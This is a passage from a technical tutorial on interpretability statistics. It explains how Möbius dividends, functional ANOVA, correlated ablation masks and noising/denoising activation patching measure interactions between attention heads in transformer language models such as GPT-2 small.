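The dividend of A and B is −0.4 in the right-hand column, equal to the ANOVA term from before, and −2.3 in the middle column. The Möbius transform is the same alternating sum in both columns, applied to different numbers. Corollary 1 is about how ANOVA terms follow from averages, and Fumagalli and colleagues describe it as following directly from the definitions. It does not justify computing a dividend from four ablation runs and calling it an averaged effect.

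There is one kind of ANOVA for which the two columns coincide. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three, according to what happens to the inputs outside S:

- Baseline ANOVA fixes them at one reference value each.
- Marginal ANOVA averages them over their joint distribution, ignoring the values of the inputs in S.
- Conditional ANOVA averages them over their distribution given the values of the inputs in S.

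If the reference is the intact model, baseline ANOVA at the fully ablated point uses the raw table, and its interactions equal the Möbius dividends. A paper that reports "functional ANOVA" interactions may therefore be reporting either these dividends or the interactions under another distribution, so the reader has to find out which distribution it used.

By their Theorem 2, conditional ANOVA equals marginal ANOVA when the inputs are independent. If the function is also multilinear (a sum of products, each containing any input at most once), both equal baseline ANOVA with the average input as the reference. In a simulation with four normally distributed inputs, the three kinds of ANOVA gave different explanations only when the inputs were correlated.

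The equation for Y in terms of x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub> and x<sub>C</sub> is multilinear, so the theorem applies to any ablation table with independent masks. The averaged effects are dividends measured from the point where each x<sub>i</sub> equals p<sub>i</sub>. When each p<sub>i</sub> is one half, this point represents a model with every head half ablated and an output of 2.35. No run produces this model, because the reference point is a statistical summary of many ablated models. A researcher could set each activation halfway between its two values, but the network is not multilinear in its activations, so the output would generally not be 2.35.

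### Dividends from Fourier coefficients

Software for finding interactions often returns Fourier coefficients, so it helps to be able to convert them. The formula that Kang and colleagues give, and that Butler and colleagues repeat, is

m(S) = (−2)<sup>|S|</sup> × the sum of F(T) over every group T that contains S,

where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T. With masks defined by the parts kept, the coefficients for AB and ABC are −0.4 and +0.175, and the formula gives 4 × (−0.4 + 0.175) = −0.9.

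This is the interaction in the last column of the earlier table. When S lists the parts that are kept, the empty set is the model with everything removed, and the dividends are measured from that model. In the attention-head experiment of Butler and colleagues, the reference would be a Llama model with all 96 heads in a group of layers set to zero. To measure from the intact model instead, we define masks by the parts ablated, which reverses the sign of the ABC coefficient. The result is then 4 × (−0.4 − 0.175) = −2.3.

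The convention is easy to get wrong. Kang and colleagues first define S as the set of words they mask, but shortly afterwards define it to contain the words they leave in place. Their derivation, which Butler and colleagues cite as their source, confirms the misprint suspected earlier. The correct factor for the Banzhaf interaction index is (−2)<sup>|S|</sup>.

### The same choice in genetics

Geneticists have debated which reference to use for much longer than interpretability researchers. They call interactions between mutations epistasis. Each position in a protein is a factor with two levels, original and mutated. The output is often an energy, because the effects of independent mutations on energy should add up. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, compare the two definitions in use. Biochemists measure epistasis relative to the natural,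 or "wild-type", protein, which gives dividends. Background-averaged epistasis instead gives averaged differences with p at one half.

Their first example has three mutations, two in a protein domain and one in the short peptide that it binds. The interaction between the peptide mutation and one of the domain mutations is −2.33 kcal/mol when measured from the wild type, and −1.50 when averaged over the absence and presence of the other domain mutation. The three-way interaction is 1.67. These measured values agree with the conversion formula, since −2.33 + 0.5 × 1.67 ≈ −1.50.

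The single mutations differ even more. The peptide mutation weakens binding by 2.22 kcal/mol in the wild type but strengthens it by 1.54 kcal/mol when the other domain mutation is already present. Its average effect is only −0.41 kcal/mol, which Poelwijk and colleagues consider the better summary. Members of the protein's large family have different residues at these positions, and the peptide mutation does not generally weaken binding across the family. Poelwijk and colleagues think averaging measures how far an effect transfers from one system to another, which they describe as the usual purpose of such experiments.

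That argument doesn't carry over easily to ablation. Related proteins with other residues exist in nature, but nobody uses GPT-2 small with a random half of its heads missing. A study of how the model completes a sentence is about the intact model, so the intact model is the obvious reference. Averaging makes more sense when the damaged models are themselves of interest, as in pruning, which aims to find a large set of heads that the model can do without.

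Poelwijk and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their field. Most of the variants in a full average would be unlikely to function, and they write that averages over them "are not meaningful" for learning about native systems. One of their remedies is to average only over backgrounds with few mutations. For a network, this would mean limiting the number of ablated components per mask, although the components would then no longer be independent.

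In Poelwijk and colleagues' second example, four mutations in a potassium channel have a four-way interaction of 19.07. Measured from the wild type, the lower-order effects are also large, with average sizes of 6.9 for single mutations, 7.9 for pairs and 11.1 for triples. Background averaging reduces these to between 1.6 and 2.0, and Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four-way term dominates. But averaged differences inflate high-order terms. When the published values are converted into shares of variance, the four-way term accounts for 19 percent and the main effects for 52 percent, with one mutation alone accounting for 41 percent. The four-way interaction is strong, but lower-order effects account for most of the variation among the 16 variants.

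### Is averaging more accurate?

A later dispute concerned precision. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 protein datasets without a reference sequence. They argued that the proteins had less high-order epistasis than earlier studies reported, and that reference-based methods were more sensitive to measurement error. In reply, Dupic, Phillips and Desai defended some of those earlier studies in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (2024).

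They agreed that estimating high-order dividends by subtracting single measurements is a bad idea. Each estimate uses very few runs, and if one run is missing, no interaction that needs it can be computed. But most of the original studies had fitted all the data by least squares, with the mutations coded as 0 and 1. Recoding them as −1 and +1 gives the same predictions, and each set of coefficients can be converted into the other. In a simulation with 12 sites, noise and interactions of up to three mutations, the two regressions recovered identical landscapes at every noise level, while plain subtraction explained much less of the variance.

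The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. In a small example from Dupic and colleagues, two mutations have no effect separately and an effect of 1 together. Measured from the wild type, the whole result is interaction, but the reference-free analysis also finds two main effects, which make up two thirds of the variance. Two heads that can replace each other show the same pattern, since ablating either one alone has no effect. If two heads need each other, ablating either one from the intact model has a large effect, and everything looks like interaction when measured from the fully ablated model. So a claim that a system is "mostly additive" or "mostly interactive" can be tested only with a stated reference or averaging distribution.

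For a single pair, averaging improves precision only because it uses more runs. Suppose ten components are under test and each run has an independent error of size σ, which comes from sampling the prompts, since a forward pass on fixed prompts has no random error. The dividend of one pair uses four runs and has an error of 2σ. The averaged difference uses all 1,024 runs and has an error of σ/8. Repeating the four runs 256 times with fresh prompts would also take 1,024 runs and give an error of σ/8. The full design is more efficient because the same 1,024 runs serve all 45 pairs, which was Fisher's argument for factorial experiments.

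If only a few pairs matter, the fixed reference needs fewer runs. All single and pair dividends of the 26 IOI heads need 1 + 26 + 325 = 352 masks, compared with 67 million for the full table. High-order dividends are harder to estimate accurately, because the dividend of a group of k components combines 2<sup>k</sup> runs and their errors accumulate. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm built on the Möbius transform failed in practice for this reason. They use the Fourier transform because small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients.

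A regression with 0/1 codes can also give coefficients that are not dividends. If we fit the eight runs of the example with these codes but leave out the three-way term, the AB coefficient is −1.6, not the dividend of −2.3 that we would expect from the coding. The coefficient for A is −0.85, which is neither its simple effect in the intact model (−0.5) nor its main effect (−1.15), and the fit puts the intact model at 4.175 instead of 4.0. Poelwijk and colleagues likewise found that the pair terms of a pairwise regression on their protein data equalled the background-averaged ones. Pairwise coefficients from 0/1 masks therefore do not necessarily measure effects relative to the intact model. Dupic and colleagues note that the two codings can also give different results if the regression includes a penalty that favours small or few coefficients, as many methods for large numbers of components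 do. A table with a single nonzero dividend can have many nonzero Fourier coefficients.

### Interactions that do not depend on the baseline level

A version of this problem arises in political science survey experiments, where respondents compare, for example, candidates who differ in age, party and profession. The usual interaction effect is a second difference from a baseline level of each factor. When factors have three or more levels, the choice of baseline can change the size of one interaction relative to others. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (Egami and Imai, 2019) proposes the average marginal interaction effect to avoid this. It is the average effect of changing two factors together from a baseline combination, minus the average effects of changing each one separately. Differences between these interaction effects are the same for every baseline.

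In the three-head example with p = 1/2, if the baseline for A and B is the intact model, their measure is 0 for ablating both heads and +0.8 for ablating only A. If the baseline is "A intact, B ablated", the values become −0.8 and 0, but the difference between them is still −0.8. Only the comparison between combinations has a fixed meaning, so the zero in the first case doesn't mean that A and B don't interact.

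When each component has two levels, swapping the labels "intact" and "ablated" can only change the sign of an averaged second difference, so ordinary ablation studies gain little from this. It becomes useful when each component has several levels, such as intact, set to zero, and replaced by its mean. But the measure still depends on how often each level occurs. If the ablation probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the difference of −0.8 becomes −1.94.

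## What does dependence among components do to the decomposition?

The ANOVA of the three-head table assumed independent masks, so knowing that a run ablates A gives no information about whether it also ablates B. But the components of a network are plainly not independent in every sense, since they process the same prompts and early ones feed later ones. People use the word "dependence" for three different things here:

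- Masks can be correlated, if the experimenter tends to ablate A and B in the same runs. The experimenter has full control over this.
- Activations can be correlated across prompts, because two heads respond to the same features of the text. This matters when a researcher draws replacement values from data.
- One component can feed another, so that ablating the first changes what the second computes. This causal dependence can produce interactions, but it does not make the factors of a designed experiment dependent. A coin flip that decides whether to ablate A is unaffected by what C sends to A.

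### Correlated masks in an additive network

Take an invented network in which the effects of two heads add exactly:

Y = 4 − x<sub>A</sub> − 2x<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the sampling scheme mostly ablates whole layers, and heads A and B are in the same layer. The scheme ablates both heads in 40 percent of runs, neither in 40 percent, only A in 10 percent and only B in 10 percent. It still ablates each head in half of the runs.

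The usual method estimates A's main effect as the average output with A ablated minus the average with A intact. When A is ablated, B is also ablated in 80 percent of runs, so the average is 4 − 1 − 1.6 = 1.4. When A is intact, B is ablated in only 20 percent of runs, so the average is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. A's main effect therefore appears to be −2.2, although ablating A always lowers the output by 1. Likewise, B's main effect appears to be −2.6 instead of −2.

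The recipe also gives a nonzero interaction. The overall mean is 2.5, so the interaction term when both heads are ablated is 1.0 − 1.4 − 1.2 + 2.5 = +0.9.

| Mask (A, B) | Probability | Y | "Interaction" from conditional averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 4 | −0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | +0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 2 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 | +0.9 |

The second difference of the last column is 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0, so this term contains no interaction. It consists of two main effects with the wrong sign, +1.2 for A and +0.6 for B, which are the amounts by which the recipe overstated the damage from each head. The terms still add up to the right output in every row, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake.

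Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same pattern for a linear function of two correlated, normally distributed inputs. Conditional ANOVA averages over the other inputs given the values of the fixed ones. This adds part of each input's effect to the other's main effect, and a spurious interaction cancels these additions.

If all four masks have been run, the simplest remedy is to give the four rows equal weight, which yields effects of −1 and −2 and no interaction. A new study can mask each component independently. A different decomposition is necessary when the correlated distribution is of interest, for example because a pruning method removes heads in clusters, or when nobody can set the factors independently.

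### Main effects that may overlap

With independent factors, the product of any two different ANOVA terms averages to zero. The generalised decompositions require this only when one term's factors include all of the other's. For example, the AB interaction must be orthogonal to every function of A alone and every function of B alone, but the main effects of A and B may be correlated with each other. Charles Stone used this condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, in 1994, and Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007. Among all sets of terms that meet the condition, we look for the set whose sum has the smallest squared error, with each input weighted by its probability. Hooker was concerned that the usual diagnostics for machine-learning models put too much weight on inputs that rarely occur.

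In the example, the condition forces the interaction to average to zero over B at each level of A. The difference in average output between "A ablated" and "A intact" then has only two sources, A's own effect a and whatever B's effect b contributes through the correlation. Ablating A goes with a rise of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the probability that B is ablated, and the reverse holds for B. This gives two equations:

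−2.2 = a + 0.6b

−2.6 = b + 0.6a

The solution is a = −1 and b = −2, which leaves nothing for the interaction.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, set up this system for any two dependent inputs and solve it iteratively. They estimate one main effect, subtract its contribution to the other input's averages, re-estimate the other main effect, and repeat. In the example, each round reduces the error to 36 percent of its previous size. The procedure converges unless one input is a function of the other.

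*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) describes the same correction geometrically. Each term is a direction in a space of functions, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is their correlation. The directions for A and B have a correlation of 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A conditional average projects Y perpendicularly onto A's direction, which picks up some of B's effect because the two directions aren't at right angles. An oblique projection instead travels parallel to the other directions, as we do when we read a position off a map whose grid lines don't cross at right angles. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that alternating sums of conditional averages give the terms of their decomposition only if the inputs are independent.

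### A real interaction under correlated masks

Il Idrissi and colleagues solve the case of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, which also describes two components that can each be ablated. They look for four vectors, each with one entry per combination of levels: a constant, one that depends only on the first input, one that depends only on the second, and an unrestricted one that represents the interaction. Together the vectors have nine unknowns, which nine equations determine up to sign. Each vector must have length 1, the constant must be orthogonal to the other three, and the interaction must be orthogonal to both main effects. The two main effects need not be orthogonal to each other. Four more equations fit the vectors to the function, and they solve all thirteen with computer algebra.

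For the mask probabilities above, the interaction vector is 0.5 where the two heads are in the same state and −2 where they differ. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for inputs with any finite number of levels. With two levels, the entry for each combination is +1 or −1 divided by the probability of that combination, up to a scaling factor. Here the formula gives 1/0.4 = 2.5 and −1/0.1 = −10, which are in the same ratio as 0.5 and −2. When all masks are equally likely, the division only rescales the vector, which leaves the +1 and −1 pattern of the Fourier transform.

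Champion, Chastaing and colleagues (2013) take a third route in *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables Application to Sensitivity Analysis*. They multiply two single-input functions and subtract the part of the product that a constant and main effects can explain. With ablated coded as +1 and intact as −1, the product of A's and B's codes averages 0.6. Subtracting this average leaves 0.4 where the heads agree and −1.6 where they differ, the same pattern as before.

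Heads A and B of the running example do interact, with a second difference of −2.3 while C is intact. This number is the same under any mask distribution that includes all four combinations, but the size of the interaction term is not:

| | Independent masks | Correlated masks |
|---|---|---|
| Term when A and B are in the same state | −0.575 | −0.23 |
| Term when only one is ablated | +0.575 | +0.92 |
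| Share of the variance | 22.5% | 10.5% |
| Main effects of A and B | −1.65 and −1.35 | −1.65 and −1.35 |
| Main effects from conditional averages | −1.65 and −1.35 | −2.46 and −2.34 |

The correlated scheme rarely ablates just one of the two heads, and only in those runs can one head compensate for the other. The interaction's share of the variance is therefore less than half as large as before, even though the heads' ability to compensate for each other hasn't changed. The corrected main effects are the same in both columns only because the example's probabilities are symmetric. In general, they also depend on the mask distribution.

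### Variance shares with a covariance term

In the additive example, A's term has a variance of 0.25 and B's has 1.00. The outputs have a variance of 1.85. The missing 0.60 is twice the covariance of the two main effects:

0.25 + 1.00 + 0.60 = 1.85.

It arises because the scheme usually ablates both heads or neither, so their losses tend to coincide.

Chastaing and colleagues define a sensitivity index that adds to each term's variance its covariances with other terms. A then gets (0.25 + 0.30)/1.85 = 30 percent and B gets 70 percent. These indices always sum to 1, but they can be negative. If we reverse the correlation, so that the scheme usually ablates exactly one head, the covariance term becomes −0.60 and the total variance falls to 0.65. A's index is then (0.25 − 0.30)/0.65, or −8 percent, although ablating A lowers the network's performance by 1 in every state. Il Idrissi and colleagues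 report the two parts separately, as a "structural" and a "correlative" contribution. This is safer for ablation studies, because the correlative part may reflect only how the experimenter drew the masks.

They also propose comparing the results with those for an independent version of the inputs, which keeps each input's distribution but removes the dependence between inputs. For natural data, this version is a mathematical construction that may include impossible inputs, but for masks anyone can run it as an experiment. In the example, when the inputs are independent, 20 percent of the variance comes from A, 80 percent from B and none from the interaction.

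Ordinary Sobol' indices can be badly misleading when inputs are dependent. Chastaing and colleagues tested them on Y = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> with correlated inputs. The estimates were 0.64 and 0.65 for the main effects and 0.41 for the interaction, which add up to 1.7 instead of 1. The correct values of Chastaing and colleagues' own indices are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. For each main effect, 0.25 comes from the input's own variance and 0.14 from the covariance.

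In their Theorem 3, Fumagalli and colleagues explain where the ordinary approach fails. They define a game in which the value of a group of inputs is the variance of the conditional average given that group. If the inputs are independent, a group's Möbius dividend in this game is the variance of its ANOVA term. Dependence adds the covariances between the ANOVA terms of any two different groups whose union is that group.

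In the mask example, the game's values are 1.21 for A, 1.69 for B and 1.85 for both, so the pair's dividend is 1.85 − 1.21 − 1.69 = −1.05. This is the sum of the spurious interaction term's variance, 0.67, and the covariances' contribution, −1.72. Dividing the dividend by the total variance gives an interaction share of −57 percent in a network without interactions. Readers can at least see from the negative sign that something is wrong. If we use only the variance of the spurious term, the share is 36 percent, which looks plausible.

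The formula Chastaing and colleagues print for the ordinary indices also works by subtraction, and would give their interaction an index of 1 − 0.64 − 0.65 = −0.29. They published 0.41, so that figure is probably the variance of the leftover term.

### What the masks must allow

Each decomposition requires some limit on the dependence. Chastaing and colleagues consider every way of splitting the inputs into two blocks, and divide the probability of each combination of input values by the probability it would have if the blocks were independent. This ratio must always be at least some fixed positive number. In the example, the rarest masks have a probability of 0.1 where independence would give 0.25, so the ratio is 0.4 and the condition holds. It fails if the values in each block can occur separately but never together.

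Il Idrissi and colleagues replace this with two weaker conditions. The first, non-perfect functional dependence, requires that no group of inputs determine another unless one contains the other. The second, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, limits how strongly groups may be correlated overall. It requires a certain matrix to be positive definite. The matrix has 1s on the diagonal, and each other entry is minus the largest correlation that functions of two groups can have after everything the groups share is removed. For two inputs, this only means that the largest correlation must be less than 1.

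Some natural ways of drawing masks break the first condition. If a study always ablates A and B together, it can estimate only their joint effect. The problem is subtler when a study ablates exactly 13 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit in every run. The states of any two heads have a correlation of only −0.04, but the states of any 25 heads determine the state of the last one, so we can add any number t to the effect of every head and subtract 13t from the constant without changing any predicted output. We can therefore estimate the difference between two heads' effects, but not either effect on its own.

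A decomposition can also be unique when the experiment hasn't measured the interaction. Suppose a study tests a network with both heads intact, with only A ablated and with only B ablated, but never with both ablated. This design satisfies both conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues. The interaction in the unique decomposition is exactly zero, because a constant and two main effects can fit any three outputs. It would be zero whether the heads back each other up or work independently. The stricter condition of Chastaing and colleagues excludes this design.

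Ferrere and colleagues likewise prove that their coefficients are unique only if every combination has a positive probability. Otherwise several sets of coefficients fit, and the researchers prefer the simplest set, made of low-order terms. They report that main effects and pairs often reproduce a model's output well on tabular data. Assuming this in advance for ablations would presuppose what the experiment is meant to test, because a preference for low-order terms could hide interactions such as self-repair. When all combinations are available, Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact solution at about 10,000 combinations, which is enough for 13 components with two levels each.

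They also remark that real data rarely meet the conditions under which the Fourier transform and ANOVA coincide. An ablation experiment can meet these conditions by design, which is a considerable advantage over most other uses of functional ANOVA.

### Replacement activations: clean or realistic

The experimenter controls the masks but not the activations. When an ablation replaces a head's activation with one from another prompt, the replacement values have correlations that the network and the text produced.

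Suppose two heads each signal whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and their signals always agree on ordinary text. A later component adds 1 to the logit difference if the signals agree and subtracts 1 if they don't. A researcher ablates a head by inserting its activation from a random prompt, and half the prompts have plural subjects.

| Ablated heads | Average contribution, separate prompts | Average contribution, shared prompt |
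|---|---|---|
| neither | +1 | +1 |
| first only | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | +1 |
| Interaction (second difference) | +1 | +2 |

The two signals are independent and disagree half the time if each head's replacement comes from its own prompt, but they always agree if both replacements come from the same prompt. The single ablations are identical under the two schemes, and only the joint ablation differs. If the later component just added the two signals, the averages would be the same in every row. Running the joint ablation both ways therefore tests, with little extra compute, whether the rest of the network responds to the combination.

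Drawing the two heads' replacements from separate prompts gives the cleaner decomposition, because neither replacement carries information about the other. But half of the joint ablations then contain a contradiction that no ordinary prompt produces. Fumagalli and colleagues make this point about a model's input features, where averaging as if groups of features were unrelated evaluates the model in "sparsely sampled or unseen regions of the input space". The measured interaction may then reflect how the network handles contradictory activations.

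Drawing the replacement activations from a shared prompt keeps the ablated heads consistent with each other, but not with the intact heads. In the example, ablating even one head can make it signal a plural while the other still signals a singular. To avoid this contradiction, the researcher would have to draw replacements only from prompts on which the intact head has its current activation. But in this extreme case, the ablated head also has its current signal on all of those prompts, so the replacement would change nothing and both heads would appear to have no effect.

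The same limit applies to studies that only observe activations. If the two signals always agree, a network that uses only the first head gives the same output on every ordinary prompt as one that uses only the second. Each signal determines the other, which violates the first condition of Il Idrissi and colleagues. A similar dependence is inevitable in a transformer when a study includes enough components. Without dropout or other randomness, a head's activation is an exact function of the residual stream below it, and so of the token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. If a study tests the head together with all of these, no unique decomposition exists over their natural values.

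When components are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a decomposition can exist and still be hard to estimate. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the inverse-probability formula to continuous inputs, provided the joint density stays above some positive number over the whole range, so every combination of values must be possible. The formula divides by densities, so the interaction terms are largest at the rarest combinations, and a few unusual prompts could dominate the estimate. The paper's experiments use tabular data, not activations, so they don't show how serious this problem would be in a language model.

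How realistic the replacements need to be depends on the study's question. A researcher who wants to know which of two redundant heads the network uses has to make their outputs conflict, so separate replacements are the right tool. For estimating what a pair of heads does on ordinary text, taking both replacements from the same prompt is the better default, because an effect that appears only when the outputs conflict may not matter for ordinary behaviour. A second prompt that differs only in the feature under study can reduce the conflict.

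### When one component feeds another

In the running example, head C sends information to A and B. The masks are still independent if we draw them by separate coin flips, so the ordinary ANOVA applies without covariance terms. Causal dependence appears as interactions in the outputs.

How large these are depends on what the downstream head does after the upstream head has been ablated. The researcher can leave it free to recompute its activation from the changed input, freeze it at its activation from the intact run, or ablate it as well. The table compares two invented circuits in which ablating a head removes its contribution. In the relay, the upstream head directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference, and the downstream head adds 1.5 if it receives the upstream signal. In the backup circuit, the upstream head directly adds 2.0, and the downstream head adds 1.5 only if the upstream signal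 is missing.

| Run | Relay | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| both heads intact | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| upstream ablated, downstream free | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| upstream ablated, downstream frozen | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| only downstream ablated | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| both ablated | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Interaction, downstream free | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Interaction, downstream frozen | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the downstream head free, ablating the upstream head lowers the output by 2.0 in the relay and by 0.5 in the backup circuit. With the downstream head frozen, the drops are 0.5 and 2.0. The free run measures the upstream head's total effect, including later components' responses, while the frozen run measures only the part that does not pass through the downstream head. The two procedures can therefore produce completely different rankings of heads by importance, even when neither contains an error.

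The interactions in the table come entirely from the downstream head's response, so they vanish when the researcher prevents that response. Both circuits have the same main effects over the free runs, so only the sign of the interaction distinguishes the relay from the backup.

Here, the upstream head has the same effect whether the downstream head is frozen or ablated, because the two heads' contributions add at the end. This need not hold in a real network. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by its size, so removing the downstream head's output changes how the upstream head's contribution is scaled. In the running example, ablating C reduces performance by 0.2 when A and B are both ablated. This may differ from C's direct effect, which has to be measured with A and B frozen. That requires another run, which the eight masks don't include.

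Freezing a head also creates an unrealistic state. In the relay, the frozen head keeps passing on a signal that the upstream head no longer sends, so later components receive a combination of signals that the intact network would not produce. Freezing is thus a third level of the factor, alongside intact and ablated. A study that freezes only some components should record which ones are frozen in each run.

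If a researcher freezes every later component and the scaling factor of the final normalisation, all interactions in the logit difference are zero, regardless of how the network behaves when its components are free to respond. Any transformer of this design would therefore show no interactions under these conditions.

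## What does a standard patching experiment look like as a two-by-two design?

Activation patching uses two prompts, so even an experiment on a single component has two factors. One is the component's activation, which comes from either a clean prompt or a corrupted one. The other is the prompt that the rest of the model processes. Many studies test only half of the resulting two-by-two table. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all of it for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, and the heads ranked very differently in the two halves.

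### Four forward passes

The clean prompt in their main experiment is an ordinary IOI sentence, in which one name appears twice. The corrupted prompt has the same template but new names, none of which repeats. Researchers call this the pABC corruption. For any one head, the two factors give four runs:

| | Head's activation from the clean prompt | Head's activation from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
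| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | clean run | noised run |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | denoised run | corrupted run |

Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much performance falls, while denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much performance recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

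In factorial terms, both are simple effects of the same component, measured in different rows of the table. Their names come from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

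The interaction, INT, is the difference between the two rows:

INT = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted) = NIE − PIE.

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. A noising experiment measures the component's effect on the corrupted prompt plus its interaction with everything else that differs between the prompts, and it can't separate the two.

Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9, with both numbers counted from zero) is one of the three name movers. Denoising it raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Its INT is −2.281.

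Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't compute a main effect, but it follows directly from their numbers. If both rows count equally, the main effect is the average of the two simple effects:

(NIE + PIE)/2 = PIE + INT/2.

For L9H9 this is 2.575 − 1.14 = 1.43. More generally, if the clean prompt has weight q and the corrupted prompt has weight 1 − q, the averaged effect is PIE + q × INT. Noising is the case q = 1 and denoising is the case q = 0, so each puts all the weight on one row.

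These effects are clean minus corrupted, so a positive value means the clean activation helps. In the earlier sections, a main effect was ablated minus intact, which has the opposite sign. INT has the same sign either way, because swapping the labels of both factors reverses its sign twice. As before, it is negative when the component and the rest of the model can replace each other and positive when each depends on the other.

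The second factor changes the token vectors, every earlier component and the other heads in the same layer all at once. Neither factor fixes the later components, which recompute from whatever input they receive. INT is therefore an interaction with the rest of the model as a block, and interactions with different parts of that block can cancel each other out.

Filling the full table takes about twice as many forward passes as filling the usual half. A noising sweep over 144 heads takes 146 forward passes per prompt pair: the clean run, the corrupted run that supplies the replacements, and one patched run per head. Denoising every head adds another 144.

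### The same table in logic and medicine

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between noising and denoising. If a later component needs the right signal from both A and B (an AND gate), noising A has an effect but denoising A has none. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), denoising A has an effect but noising A has none.

The change from the corrupted run to the clean run also splits into parts:

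Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) = PIE + PDE + INT.

PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(noised) − Y(corrupted), the effect of changing everything except the component. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a textbook example in which interaction accounts for the entire total effect. A drug activates a protein, and the two attack a disease together, but neither affects the disease alone. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers. The interaction is an AND gate, which denoising would miss.

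The terminology varies between fields. In 2001, Judea Pearl defined the natural indirect effect (NIE) with the rest of the system in its baseline state, which is the PIE here. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses clearer names for the two quantities, the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. In a medical paper, "NIE" may mean the equivalent of denoising.

Epidemiologists call INT mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for it, as one part of a decomposition by Tyler VanderWeele. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that analysts often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance and argue that it can be informative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same position on INT in neural networks.

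### When the interaction must vanish

INT depends on how the later layers respond to a change in the residual stream. Let z be the stream at the point where the component writes to it, and let Ψ be the whole computation from there to the output, so that Y = Ψ(z). In the corrupted run, the stream is z′. Making the component's activation clean adds a vector δ<sub>M</sub>, and making everything else clean adds δ<sub>B</sub>. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram:

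INT = Ψ(z′ + δ<sub>M</sub> + δ<sub>B</sub>) − Ψ(z′ + δ<sub>M</sub>) − Ψ(z′ + δ<sub>B</sub>) + Ψ(z′).

Suppose the stream is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ<sub>M</sub> = 1 and δ<sub>B</sub> = 3. The outputs are 0 for the corrupted run, 1 for the denoised run, 9 for the noised run and 16 for the clean run, which gives a PIE of 1, an NIE of 7 and an INT of 6. Switching the component's output from corrupted to clean adds 1 to the stream on either prompt, but Ψ is steeper at the larger values of z on the clean prompt. INT is the second derivative of z², which is 2, multiplied by δ<sub>M</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub>, or 2 × 1 × 3 = 6.

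Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version by integrating twice over the parallelogram:

INT = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>T</sup> H δ<sub>B</sub>,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The size of INT is therefore at most the length of δ<sub>M</sub>, times the length of δ<sub>B</sub>, times the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram.

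INT must be zero in two cases:

- The component's activation, or everything else that reaches the stream at that point, is the same on both prompts.
- The effects of moving along δ<sub>M</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub> simply add. This includes any Ψ that is linear, apart from a constant, over the parallelogram.

Freezing every later component and the final scaling factor creates the second case, so it removes all interactions. INT can also be zero when neither case holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel. The bound is only an upper limit, so INT can be small even when the two prompts are very different.

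In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula predicts this if the average curvature stays about the same along the way.

They also tested networks compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr. Researchers use these networks to evaluate circuit discovery methods because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 programs, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output, and an interaction arises only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the inputs.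 A method that ignores interactions could score well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Wang and colleagues had sorted the heads in the IOI circuit into groups by function. Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads detect that a name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name. The table lists one or two heads from several of these groups, and its last column gives the main effect, computed from the published values.

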